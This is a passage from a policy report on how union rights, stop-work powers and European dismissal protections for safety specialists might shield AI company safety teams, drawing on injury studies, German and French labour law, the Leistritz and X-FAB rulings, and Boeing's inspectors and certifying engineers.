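A flaw in the design is that election results were not spread around the 50% line as smoothly as chance would predict, perhaps because employers and unions fight over individual ballots when the vote is very close. To address this, Sojourner and Yang adjusted for each workplace's record before the vote and repeated the analysis without the closest elections, and they found similar results. About half of newly certified unions never sign a first contract, so the figures average together unions that gained real bargaining power and unions that did not.

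Their results on injuries are much weaker. They found no statistically significant change, but their data covered only injuries OSHA found when investigating a death or catastrophe, and missed most workplace deaths. In an earlier version, *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety*, Sojourner (2014) wrote that the result on deaths was unclear either because unions had little effect or because the data were too noisy to reveal one.

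*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) used better injury data and also compared narrow union election wins with narrow losses. It found that unionisation had no detectable effect on the average injury rate. At the low end of the range, below 2 cases per 100 full-time workers a year, unionisation lowered rates further, most clearly in manufacturing and in larger bargaining units. The results at the high end were inconclusive.

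The same researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion in their 2017 paper, which followed factories before and after union elections held between 1999 and 2010. Where the union won, the rate of injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer fell from 8.76 per 100 full-time workers in the election year to 5.67 five years later. The rate also fell where the union lost, and Li and colleagues suggested that the threat of a union had pushed employers to improve safety whatever the result.

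If union elections make factories safer even when the union loses, a failed organising drive at an AI company might also win some concessions. But the study compared factories that held elections only with each other, and injury rates in American manufacturing were generally falling during the study period, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without any vote.

The two studies also differ on inspections. In the 2017 paper, complaints to OSHA rose before an election and dropped after it, most sharply where the union won. Sojourner and Yang found more inspections after a union victory, but they compared workplaces where the union won with those where it lost, over an average of more than 16 years. Workers may complain to OSHA more during a campaign, take some grievances to the union afterwards, and still call OSHA more often over the long run than they would have without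 a union.

The effect on enforcement is the better established of the two, and it came from workers using formal rights they already had. A union at an AI company could similarly help a researcher take a warning to a regulator. This would matter only if the regulator accepted complaints about risks to the public and had the power to inspect the company's models.

### The right to stop work in Norway and Sweden

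Swedish safety representatives share the Norwegian right to halt dangerous work before any inspector arrives. In most disputes over safety, the work continues while employees try to persuade a manager. Here it stops first, and the employer has to argue for restarting it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The representative judges the danger, which must be immediate in Norway and both immediate and serious in Sweden.
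2. The representative considers whether anyone can remove the danger at once by other means. In Sweden this means going to the employer first, if there is time.
3. The representative stops the work and tells the employer why. A Norwegian stop may go only as far as the representative thinks necessary to avert the danger.
4. The employer fixes the problem or calls in the labour inspectorate.
5. The inspectorate decides whether work may continue. In Sweden it can prohibit the work or lift the stop, and either side can take the decision to an administrative court.

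The Swedish paper workers' union has a form for such stops (Pappers, 2024). The representative writes down exactly when the stop began, proposes remedies, and records whether they contacted management beforehand, what position management took and why. A manager signs to confirm receipt. The stop lasts until the employer has carried out the proposed remedies or the authority has ruled, and it applies even if the employer offers to do the job personally.

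Swedish representatives can also stop work that an employee does alone if safety requires it, even when the danger is not immediate. They can stop dangerous work by agency staff too. As in Norway, the representatives are not liable for the employer's losses.

It is hard to know how often safety representatives use their power to stop work. If an employer fixes a fault quickly, the inspectorate has nothing to decide, so the official record of disputes will miss some stops. It will also miss every case in which a manager gave way as soon as a stop was mentioned. Sweden also has no reliable total of safety representatives to compare with a count of stops. Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, closed its register of representatives in 2008 after years of discrepancies with the unions' lists. Many of the errors arose because nobody reported that a representative had left the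 role.

A study by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, concluded that the right to stop work functions in practice in Norway and that few people know this. However, there is no published figure for how often the right is used. The study also drew partly on case studies of workplaces where representatives and managers worked closely together, and the worst disputes over stopping work would probably occur elsewhere.

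Andersen, Bråten and Huseby (2025) surveyed Norwegian managers and safety representatives for *Kartlegging av verneombudenes arbeid*, a study by the research institute Fafo. They also interviewed 46 chief safety representatives in construction, industry, services, local government and hospitals. Few representatives described their relations with management as poor. Nearly half spent less than two hours on the role in a normal week, which leaves little time to examine anything complicated.

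The system worked worst in the smallest firms and in those without a collective agreement or union representatives. In 2024, a legal change required firms with five or more employees, rather than ten, to have a safety representative. This extended the duty to more than 41,000 additional businesses and may have made such problems more common.

Andersen and her co-authors also found that firms with their own health and safety staff, an occupational health service or union representatives were more likely to have a safety representative and to involve that person in safety work. Of these studies, this one comes closest to examining how representatives and an internal safety function affect each other, and it suggests that the two tend to be mutually supportive. The survey cannot establish which came first, and a firm that takes safety seriously may simply have both. It also did not test what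 happens to the representative or the safety staff when management turns against one of them.

### Do managers make different decisions?

Injury studies provide little evidence about decisions such as closing a department or moving its budget. A few studies are more relevant because they measure what companies do with their money, staff and waste.

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Schauf and Schoonjans, 2022) applied the close-election method to toxic waste at American industrial sites from 1991 to 2020. Recycling or treating waste on site protects neighbours by keeping it out of their surroundings, but exposes workers to it. Sites where unions narrowly won did significantly less recycling, treatment and burning for energy. The unions may have been protecting their members from dangerous handling, but the sites may also have treated less waste because they produced less. Either way, a decision that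 affects the public changed after workers organised, without clearly benefiting the public.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used a sudden change in German law to study employee seats on company boards. The law had required stock corporations of any size to give employees a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The legislature dropped this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that were incorporated after 10 August 1994, while slightly older companies generally remained bound. The paper compared companies founded on either side of that date.

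The seats had no measurable effect on wages and no clear effect on profits. Companies with employee directors outsourced less of their production and invested more in buildings and equipment, although owners had feared that giving workers a say would drive investment away. The outsourcing result is more relevant to a safety team, because it means that employee directors, or the discussions their presence forces, can affect which work a company keeps in-house.

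The comparison is strong because the law changed abruptly and founders had little opportunity to choose whether their company fell before or after the cutoff date. But it mostly covers smaller companies, and the shareholders' side can always outvote worker representatives who hold only a third of the seats. The findings provide little evidence about the near-parity boards of Germany's largest companies.

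In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence on board seats and workplace bodies such as works councils. They concluded that the effects on workers and firms are zero or small and positive, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability are possible. They also studied national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on economies as a whole or on the quality of industrial relations.

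Works councils are particularly hard to study because employees choose whether to elect one. They may do so when they expect job cuts, and a simple comparison would then make the council look like the cause of those cuts.

The review offers three explanations for the small effects. Codetermination laws give workers little real authority. The countries that adopt them tend to have a lot of informal consultation already, so a legal right adds less. The laws may also overlap with unions and collective bargaining. The first explanation would apply just as much at an AI company, where worker representatives with a minority of board seats could ask why management had dissolved a safety team but could not reverse the decision. The second is more encouraging, because a right to be heard might make a bigger difference in a company that consults its staff very little.

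Finland introduced weaker rights in 1991, when a law entitled employees in companies with at least 150 staff to representation on the board or on another management or advisory body. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared the companies the law covered with smaller ones, before and after it took effect. Productivity, investment per worker and the covered companies' chances of survival rose slightly. Job security, health and wages improved a little at most. A 2008 reform that extended workplace-level representation to smaller firms had similarly limited effects.

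These averages could hide a real benefit to a small team. Thirty safety researchers in a company of 3,000 are 1% of the staff, so even if employee directors saved all 30 jobs, total employment would barely change, and a study of hundreds of companies would not detect the effect. The data also do not show whether a team that kept its salaries also kept its authority.

In the Finnish study, representation had no effect on how many people left their jobs voluntarily, although economists had long expected employees with a voice to be less likely to quit. If that result carries over to AI companies, a seat for employees on the board would not have prevented many of the individual departures of safety staff from OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo described.

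## Where does the law protect a company's own safety specialists from dismissal?

Several European countries give extra protection from dismissal to specialists whom companies must appoint by law, such as company doctors, safety engineers and data protection officers. Their job, much like an AI safety team's, is to find problems in the company that pays them. In some countries, the company also needs the agreement of workers' representatives before it can remove them. None of these laws covers people who test AI models, but they are the closest precedents for a law that would.

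| Who or what the law protects | Who must agree | If they refuse | If the employer goes ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company doctors and safety specialists | The works council | A conciliation committee decides | The removal has no effect, and a dismissal over the specialist's work is void |
| French occupational physicians | A labour inspector, after the elected staff committee gives its opinion | The employer can appeal | The dismissal is void |
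| Belgian prevention advisers | A joint committee of managers and employees | The labour inspectorate mediates, then a labour court decides | The employer owes two or three years' pay |
| Dutch safety arrangements | The works council | The employer can ask a court for permission | The decision is void if the council objects in time |
| German data protection officers | Nobody, but the employer needs just cause | Does not apply | The dismissal is void |

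### Germany's company doctors and safety engineers

Germany's Occupational Safety Act of 1973 (ASiG) requires employers to appoint company doctors and safety specialists where the size and dangers of the workplace make them necessary. The Act gives the safety specialists the task of checking equipment before anyone uses it and working methods before the company introduces them (*Gesetz über Betriebsärzte, Sicherheitsingenieure und andere Fachkräfte für Arbeitssicherheit*, published by the state labour inspectorate Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, 2013). Like people who test AI models, they do part of their work just before a launch, when a delay is most expensive.

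Under section 8, nobody may instruct these specialists on matters of expertise, and the employer may not penalise them for doing their job. They report directly to the head of the workplace. If they cannot agree with that person about a safety measure, they can take their proposal to the responsible member of the company's board. A board member who rejects it must give reasons in writing, with a copy to the works council. Safety specialists have no power to give orders, as the German accident insurer BG ETEM notes in its guidance, so management can overrule them.

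Section 9 requires the works council's consent before the employer appoints or removes one of these specialists, or widens or narrows their duties. A company would therefore need the council's agreement to keep its safety engineer but take away the engineer's responsibility for pre-launch checks. Dismissal law usually doesn't cover this. If the council refuses, the employer can go to a conciliation committee, whose decision replaces the council's consent. The council doesn't have an absolute veto, but the employer has to persuade someone outside its own management.

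In 1988 Germany's Federal Labour Court had to decide whether an employer could avoid section 9 by dismissing a doctor outright. The judgment, reproduced in Haufe's *Kündigung eines Betriebsarztes*, concerned a part-time company doctor who had fallen out with her managers. She objected to them opening her mail, refused to join a site visit to check solvent measurements, and, when asked to examine an employee who was often ill, called it a "police examination". In December 1985 the company dismissed her without notice, and also gave her notice in case the immediate dismissal was invalid. The works council had opposed her removal as company doctor, and the company never obtained a decision from the conciliation committee.

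A lower court had struck down the dismissal without notice but accepted the fallback dismissal, which the Federal Labour Court then held was void too. Section 9 mentions only removal from the post, but the judges reasoned that if it did not also cover dismissal, an employer could get rid of a doctor who pressed for expensive safety measures by ending her contract. The council's right applied from the day of her appointment, and the council could refuse for reasons that ordinary dismissal law would not recognise.

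The court did not think the doctor had behaved well, and agreed that some of her remarks were excessive. But all the company's complaints concerned her work as a doctor, so it needed the council's consent to act on them. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have struggled to dismiss Tomek Korbak over how he communicated with METR, because he was METR's technical contact. It would have had to persuade the workers' representatives or a neutral chair, and show them evidence it has not published.

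The judges left open whether the same rule applies when an employer dismisses a specialist for business reasons, or for misconduct unconnected with the job, such as damaging the employer's property. This is a serious gap, because AI companies have often dissolved safety teams without accusing anyone of anything. A 1979 ruling partly closes it by holding that management cannot decide alone whether to employ its own doctors, engage freelancers or join an outside service, because the works council also has a say. But once the company uses freelancers or an outside service, it only has to hear the council's views before ending the arrangement.

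The doctor's victory may also have been temporary. Her employer had dismissed her again in September 1986, and a court in Stuttgart had not yet ruled on that dismissal.

### France, Belgium and the Netherlands

Under France's Labour Code, an employer needs a labour inspector's authorisation to dismiss an occupational physician. The employer must first consult the elected staff committee, or the equivalent body where several companies share a medical service. The committee's opinion on the dismissal is not binding, although the physician's original appointment needs its agreement. The labour inspector then takes advice from a medical inspector before deciding. If the labour inspector refuses, the employer can appeal to the labour minister or go to the administrative courts.

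Under French law, the dismissal of an occupational physician is void without the labour inspector's authorisation. If the minister or a court later cancels an authorisation, the physician can ask for their old job or an equivalent one. The rule covers dismissals for economic reasons as well as for misconduct, so a company cannot avoid the inspector by calling the dismissal a reorganisation. This protection depends on an inspector who can tell a genuine reason from a pretext. For an occupational physician, the medical inspector supplies that expertise. A labour inspectorate would need to hire people who understand model testing before it could do the same for an AI company.

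Belgium's law of 20 December 2002 protects prevention advisers, who advise employers on safety and well-being at work. An employer may dismiss an adviser only for incompetence or for reasons unrelated to the adviser's independence. The employer must send its reasons to the adviser and ask for the agreement of the workplace committee, which includes managers and elected employees. If the committee refuses, the labour inspectorate hears both sides, tries to settle the dispute and gives an opinion. If the employer still wants to dismiss the adviser, it must take the case to a labour court.

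The Belgian procedure is demanding, but an employer that ignores it or fails to prove its case only has to pay the adviser two years' pay, or three years' pay after 15 years in the role. That would worry a small manufacturer, but a large AI company could accept it as the price of removing someone. The procedure also does not apply to serious misconduct, the closure of the business or a collective dismissal. Microsoft laid off the last of its ethics and society team as part of wider job cuts, so a Belgian-style law would probably not have required the committee's agreement.

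Dutch law focuses on the arrangements under which safety specialists work. Under article 27 of the Works Councils Act, an employer needs the works council's consent to adopt, change or withdraw a general arrangement on working conditions. Since 2017, employers have also needed its consent for their choice of prevention officer, the employee who helps manage safety at work, and for that person's place in the organisation. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission. The court grants it if the refusal was unreasonable or the company has compelling organisational, economic or social reasons.

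If the employer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council has one month to declare in writing that the decision is void. Dutch law thus lets the council undo the decision, while Belgian compensation leaves it in place. The exception for compelling economic reasons is a weakness, though, because a company racing to release a model would claim to have such reasons.

### Can a reorganisation defeat the protection?

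EU law requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. This job is closer to AI safety work than a company doctor's is, because many of the people it protects are customers, patients or other outsiders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from telling these officers how to do their tasks, and from dismissing or penalising them for doing those tasks. It leaves open what happens when the employer gives another reason.

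German law goes further where a company must have an officer. The employer can remove the officer from the post, or end their employment, only for just cause, meaning facts serious enough that nobody could reasonably expect the employer to keep the officer even through a notice period. The protection from dismissal lasts another year after the officer gives up the role.

A lawyer tested these rules when she sued her employer, the German company Leistritz, over her dismissal. Leistritz hired her in January 2018 to lead its legal team and made her its data protection officer from 1 February. In July, while she was still on probation, it dismissed her with notice. It said her job no longer existed because it had decided to outsource its data protection work and most of its legal advice.

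In LArbG Nürnberg's *Feststellung der Unwirksamkeit einer Kündigung eines Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2020), the regional labour court ruled for the dismissed data protection officer. It held that replacing an employed officer with an outside one for organisational, financial or staffing reasons was not just cause. The first court in the case had reasoned that if a decision to reorganise were enough, the employer could remove the protection whenever it liked.

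The regional court also suspected that the reorganisation was connected to how the officer had done her job. Leistritz argued that data protection carried high legal risks and needed more professional handling. But the company had known about those risks when it appointed her, and it did not explain why it could not have given her more time for the work. The judges concluded that the company was in effect criticising her performance, so the removal also broke the GDPR's own rule.

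Leistritz argued that Germany could not protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does, but the regional court rejected this too. When the company appealed again, the Federal Labour Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU held that a member state may require just cause even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks. National law must still let employers dismiss an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job properly.

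The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied that answer in August 2022. According to the ruling's headnotes, the protection is compatible with EU law and the German constitution, and it restricts the employer's freedom to run its business no more than is proportionate (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2022). In a companion ruling, the court reached the same view of the separate rule against removing an officer from the post (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023).

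Reorganisation therefore did not defeat the German protection. Under the GDPR alone, Leistritz would have had a better chance, because the officer would have had to show that it dismissed her for doing her job. She might still have won, since the company weakened its case with its own explanation, but a better-prepared employer would not make that mistake. For a law on AI safety staff, the choice between a ban on retaliation, as in the GDPR, and a just-cause rule, as in Germany, would matter more than almost any other detail. OpenAI described the end of its Superalignment team as integration into wider research. A ban on retaliation would have required the team to disprove that account, while a just-cause rule would have required OpenAI to show a much more serious reason than reorganisation.

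In practice, the officer won less. The courts declared that she was still employed and still the company's data protection officer. They ordered Leistritz to keep her on as head of the legal team while the case continued, but the first court found no legal basis for making it let her work as data protection officer in the meantime. According to Leistritz, an outside firm had taken over that work in July 2018. The final ruling came four years later. An AI safety researcher in her position would have kept a salary but had no part in the several generations of models the company released in that time.

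The officer also defeated a claim for €7,600, which Leistritz said it had lost because she missed handover meetings while she was ill and then on holiday. The company had a works council, but she could enforce the just-cause rule without its support. This is useful to a specialist whose colleagues are indifferent or hostile to the work.

The special protection can end if the company shrinks. In *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2019), decided under an earlier version of the law, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that an officer's special protection ended when staff numbers fell below the level at which the company had to have an officer, and that the year of continued protection then began. A law for AI safety staff would face a similar problem if it applied only above a certain number of employees, since a small company can train a dangerous model.

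### Can a workers' representative also be the watchdog?

A safety specialist might run for the works council because its members are protected from dismissal. But a case from Dresden shows how someone can lose the specialist post for holding both roles.

The man concerned had worked for X-FAB Dresden since 1993 and chaired its works council. In 2015 the company, its parent company and two sister companies also made him their data protection officer. In 2017 the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia objected that the two roles conflicted. It told the parent company that it would appoint an officer itself if necessary, and that the company could be fined up to €50,000 for not having a valid one. The companies had at first defended the double role, but in December 2017 they removed him as data protection officer. He sued and won in the first two courts.

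In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that a data protection officer may hold other jobs in the company, but not one in which they decide why and how it processes personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. National courts must decide this case by case, based on the company's organisation and internal rules.

In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled for the company. Its judgment, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023), explains that a works council decides for itself which employee data it needs for its legal tasks and how to use them. The chair takes part in those decisions and also represents the council. The court therefore found the conflict of interest serious enough to be just cause for removing him as data protection officer. It did not decide whether an ordinary member of a works council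 could hold both roles.

The ruling does not mean that safety staff should stay out of worker representation. A works council has no say in when a company releases an AI model, so a model tester who chaired one would not normally be reviewing their own decisions. But if the council gained a consent right over safety arrangements, as Dutch works councils have, or negotiated the conditions for a release, the tester might have to judge whether a deal they had signed was safe. An employer that wanted to remove them could then reasonably argue that they had a conflict of interest.

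The ASiG keeps the role of safety specialist separate from that of the works council. Safety specialists must inform the council about important safety matters and advise it on request, and the employer needs the council's consent to remove them from their post. An AI company's researchers could work with elected colleagues in the same way without having to stand for election themselves.

### The person, the post and the budget

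The German just-cause rule mainly protects the person. The data protection officer at Leistritz kept her job, her pay and, legally, her title, but no longer did the work. Belgian compensation protects the person even more narrowly, because it replaces the income but lets the employer fill the post with someone more compliant. French law offers the physician a way back into the job, which helps the safety function only if the physician still has work to do there.

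The works council's consent under section 9 of the ASiG protects the post more than the person in it. The consent requirement covers who fills the post and what its duties are, so the employer cannot quietly strip those duties away. Google fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, kept the team and chose its new head itself. A German employer that replaced its safety engineer, by contrast, would have to find a successor whom the works council or the conciliation committee accepted.

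The law protects specialists' budgets least. The ASiG requires employers to give their specialists the assistants, rooms, equipment and funds they need, and to pay for their training. The GDPR requires companies to give data protection officers the resources and access necessary for their tasks. Both laws leave a lot of room to argue about what is necessary. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was far more exact, and the team still struggled to hold the company to it.

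Enforcement of the ASiG's resource rules is slow. A specialist who lacks equipment has to rely on the public authority, which must hear both the employer and the works council before it can order the employer to meet its duties. Under the 2013 text, an employer that disobeyed such an order risked a fine of up to €25,000, which would be trivial for an AI company that wanted to keep its processors for product work.

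None of these laws lets the specialist or the works council block a management override. A German employer that rejects a safety proposal must explain why in writing, but it doesn't have to adopt the proposal. Written reasons would still be useful at an AI company. Under a similar rule, the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident would have received an explanation signed by a board member, and the works council would have had a copy.

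These laws also fail to combine the two features an AI safety team would need, which are a say for workers' representatives and coverage of specialists who protect people outside the company. The rules that give workers' representatives a say concern employees' health and safety, while the data protection officer, who also protects outsiders, depends on the courts and the regulator. German waste law has the same gap. A company's waste officer deals with harm to the environment, but the employer has to inform the works council about the officer's removal without needing its consent. In *Abberufung als Betriebsbeauftragter für Abfall* (2023), the Bundesarbeitsgericht described such a removal as something the employer can do unilaterally.

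### Are protected specialists more independent?

There is little good evidence on whether these laws change how specialists behave. Court cases involve specialists who had already fallen out with their employers and were willing to sue, so they don't show how many others raised an unwelcome finding because they felt secure, or kept quiet despite the protection.

The best available information is about data protection officers. In 2023, authorities across Europe, coordinated by the European Data Protection Board, surveyed these officers and the organisations that appoint them. Most officers reported that nobody instructed them on how to do their job, but the authorities found that some had too few resources or did not report regularly to top management. This fits the laws, which protect officers better against instructions than against a lack of resources or access to management. However,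 respondents may be reluctant to tell a regulator that they lack independence. The survey also did not test whether officers were more independent in countries with strong dismissal protection.

Strong protection may also discourage companies from employing specialists. The CJEU's judgment in Leistritz records a minority view among German legal writers that the just-cause rule puts economic pressure on employers to keep an officer long term. An employer can avoid this pressure by hiring an outside firm instead. The GDPR's ban on punishing officers for doing their job also covers outside officers, but they have no employment contract for the just-cause rule to protect. A similar law for AI companies could lead some to buy model testing from contractors, whom they could drop when the contract ended.

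## Have unions protected inspectors, engineers and maintenance staff in aviation and rail?

Airlines, aircraft makers and railways employ many people whose main job is to keep passengers safe, and unions represent a lot of them. These staff are a closer match for AI safety teams than the factory workers and miners in most injury studies, because the faults they miss mostly harm people outside the company. The four cases below show how much a union depends on a regulator that will act on its complaints.

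| Safety function | Threat | What the union did | Other pressures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's quality inspectors | Boeing removed thousands of checks and planned to cut up to 900 inspector posts | Won a review committee, then complained to the regulator | The regulator's ruling, two crashes, the pandemic | Weakened for at least two years, then largely restored |
| Boeing engineers who certify aircraft for the regulator | Managers' pressure and retaliation | Defended individuals and proposed a joint reporting programme | Two crashes, a new law, the regulator | Survived, but fear of retaliation continued |
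| Network Rail's maintenance teams | Fewer jobs and fewer routine inspections | Went on strike | A change of government, the rail regulator | Delayed at most |
| Airlines' confidential safety reporting | Disputes over punishing pilots who reported mistakes | Let programmes lapse or withdrew | The regulator and safety organisations urged both sides to settle | Lost for months or years at some airlines |

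### Boeing's quality inspectors

Boeing's mechanics assemble its aircraft, and quality inspectors check their work and sign off on it. In early 2019 the company had just over 3,000 inspectors around Seattle. It planned to cut about 450 inspector jobs that year and perhaps as many in 2020, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs*. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) describes the plan as moving 900 inspectors to other work, such as finding the causes of common defects.

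Under Boeing's new system, mechanics would verify many of their own tasks. The executive in charge, who had come from the car industry, argued that inspections were only 87% effective and that a second check added nothing to a stable process. District 751 of the machinists' union, the IAM, represents both the mechanics and the inspectors. It says Boeing had begun removing checks in 2017 without telling the union, and by 2019 had cut the number on each 737 MAX from 14,300 to about 11,000.

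The union also disputed Boeing's evidence, saying that mechanics and inspectors were fixing defects together without recording them, and that Boeing then dropped inspections because they had no defects on record. GeekWire reported that the union asked members to document every time someone discouraged them from reporting a problem. An inspector told The Herald that the figures showed better quality "only because the defects aren't being identified". An AI safety team could face the same problem if it settled issues informally with product engineers, since its formal tests would then seem to find very little.

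American employers can make many business decisions without a union's agreement, but they must still negotiate over the consequences for workers, which is known as effects bargaining. In April 2019 the IAM used effects bargaining to win a committee at Boeing that could review every change that removed inspections. According to the union, its representatives on the committee served full time, had backgrounds in quality assurance and could see Boeing's data. Boeing promised to restore a check if the union showed that removing it had hurt quality. The union could also take objections to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, without Boeing reviewing them first.

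The union still had to prove each case, and Boeing kept removing inspections. In the second half of 2020, committee members filed four complaints with the FAA's hotline, covering ten cases in which Boeing had replaced inspections with mechanics' own sign-offs or with random sampling. In May 2021 the FAA found that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten. In some, Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers without the right training or certification. The union says the ruling in effect ordered Boeing to reinstate the checks.

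Boeing never announced an end to the programme, but Tully concludes that it more or less ended with the ruling. The union says Boeing recalled many of the inspectors it had laid off. By January 2024 the company had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than before the pandemic.

The union deserves much of the credit. Its representatives found the ten cases and knew enough about inspection to explain what was wrong with them, and the FAA had the authority to act. Boeing had also restored checks on thousands of precisely sized fastener holes in 2019 and 2020, before the FAA ruled. But the company was under unusual scrutiny in those years, because the second of two fatal 737 MAX crashes happened in March 2019, a month before Boeing agreed to the committee.

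The increase in inspectors is weaker evidence of the union's influence than the restored checks, because Boeing would have needed more inspectors anyway. About 6,000 union members left the company between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic and the grounding of the 737 MAX cut production, and Boeing then hired heavily as orders recovered. Publicity about the next accident can't explain the increase, because Boeing added the inspectors before it happened.

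In that accident, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight over Portland, Oregon. Factory workers had opened the plug and closed it again without the four bolts that should have held it. Boeing said they had opened it without the correct paperwork, and there is no evidence that anyone told an inspector. Boeing had plenty of inspectors, but they were not sent to check work that nobody had recorded.

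The FAA reports that after the accident it put more of its own staff in Boeing's factories, stopped the company from expanding production and made it adopt a formal safety management system. The union had never won measures this strong. In September, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) still had doubts about the qualifications and independence of some people doing inspections. It also cited a May 2024 Boeing survey in which only 47% of responses about schedule pressure were favourable.

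In the 2024 contract talks, District 751 asked for the right to negotiate over aircraft safety and quality, and for a seat on Boeing's board. After a strike of more than seven weeks, it won a large pay rise but no board seat.

Boeing's inspectors kept their role, but the FAA ruled about two years after the April 2019 agreement, and Boeing delivered aircraft with fewer checks in the meantime. A union at an AI company would also need written rules on testing, so that it could show when the company broke them.

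### Engineers who certify aircraft while Boeing pays them

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to more than 1,000 Boeing employees through an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. The law requires them to act independently of Boeing, even though Boeing decides their pay and promotion. Many of the engineers belong to a union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). If a government let AI companies' own researchers certify models, those researchers would be in a similar position.

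Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX later published the results. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The union SPEEA had represented Boeing's engineers for decades by then, so having a union had not been enough to prevent these concerns.

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act banned supervisors from interfering with certification staff and gave the FAA more control over who does certification work. The Columbian's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* reports that FAA rules from 2022 also require Boeing to monitor for undue pressure, investigate it and report it to the agency. SPEEA had long complained about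 Boeing's treatment of engineers, but Congress passed the law because of the crashes.

The Act also created an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. Boeing had by then separated the management of certification staff from its design and business units. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly in decisions on salary and on who would be laid off first. The panel found several specific weaknesses:

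- Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but in practice still reported to the old ones.
- An engineer's ordinary company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of their certification work.
- Some engineers who raised concerns said their managers treated them differently afterwards or changed their assignments without being asked.
- Managers who decided on pay and discipline could also be the people investigating safety reports from their own staff.
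- Many employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, was really anonymous, and preferred to tell their manager.

FAA staff also described cases in which senior agency officials made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the certification engineers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A regulator's managers can therefore overrule engineers too, and a union that relies on the regulator has little protection when that happens.

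The panel was not entirely independent of the unions. IAM District 70's *IAM District 751 President Selected to Serve on FAA Safety Panel* says the panel's 24 members included Jon Holden, the president of District 751. IFPTE, SPEEA's parent union, says Rich Plunkett of SPEEA also served. The panel used surveys by both unions. But its other members included specialists from NASA and the FAA, and its findings on reporting lines relied partly on Boeing's own documents.

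One dispute at Boeing shows what SPEEA could do for individual engineers. Two certification engineers objected to the company's analysis on the 777 and 787, and managers resisted new assumptions that would cost money and delay production. After six months the FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing had to redo the work. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says* (2024) reports that both engineers then received identical negative performance reviews. The union says their manager admitted marking them down at the request of the managers who had to resubmit their work.

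One of the engineers left Boeing. The other filed a complaint through Speak Up. A SPEEA official went with him to the meeting where Boeing said the complaint did not meet the legal definition of retaliation and closed the case. The union appealed against his rating. In April 2024 it also went to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces US labour law, to get the report Boeing had sent the FAA. Boeing told Bloomberg (2024) that it had found the allegations unsubstantiated.

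If SPEEA's account is right, the engineers prevailed on the safety issue but got bad performance reviews for raising it. The FAA could make Boeing redo an analysis, but the union had to fight over the reviews. A bad review is much easier to justify than a dismissal. An AI company could use one to punish a researcher after a delayed release, and few outsiders would hear about it.

SPEEA had less success in changing Boeing's systems. In *Status report*, a union memo, Plunkett and Anderson (2024) say Boeing declined to sign a letter protecting employees who speak up, and told the union its involvement in the response to the FAA was unnecessary. They also say Boeing had moved or eliminated more than 60% of the SPEEA-represented jobs for planners, who write the instructions for building each aircraft, over ten years. These figures come from one side of a dispute, but a union would have little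 reason to exaggerate its own losses this much. If the figures are right, SPEEA lost most of these jobs even though it kept its recognition and its contracts.

The memo also quotes a March 2024 decision in which an administrative law judge found that Boeing had punished training pilots in April 2020 for their union activity, so joining a union for protection can itself expose employees to retaliation.

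SPEEA's most recent big dispute with Boeing was mainly about pay. *Boeing Tech Workers Reject Contract* (Brooks, 2026) reports that members rejected a four-year offer in August 2026 because they thought the raises were inadequate. The two bargaining units have 17,000 members, according to IFPTE's *SPEEA Professional Unit and Technical Unit Members Agree to Four-Year Collective Bargaining*. KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026) reports that members ratified new contracts with an immediate 10% raise on 1 October.

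The FAA has given back powers it took from Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years (Ryan, *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*). Boeing and the FAA then issued the final certificates in alternate weeks for eight months. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was similar whoever issued them, and returned the job to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

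The certification function has therefore survived, and the law protects it better than it did in 2016. Congress and the FAA were responsible for most of that improvement. The comparison of alternate weeks is good evidence about how well the aircraft were built, but it did not test whether engineers still feared that disagreeing with a manager would harm their careers.

### Network Rail and the RMT

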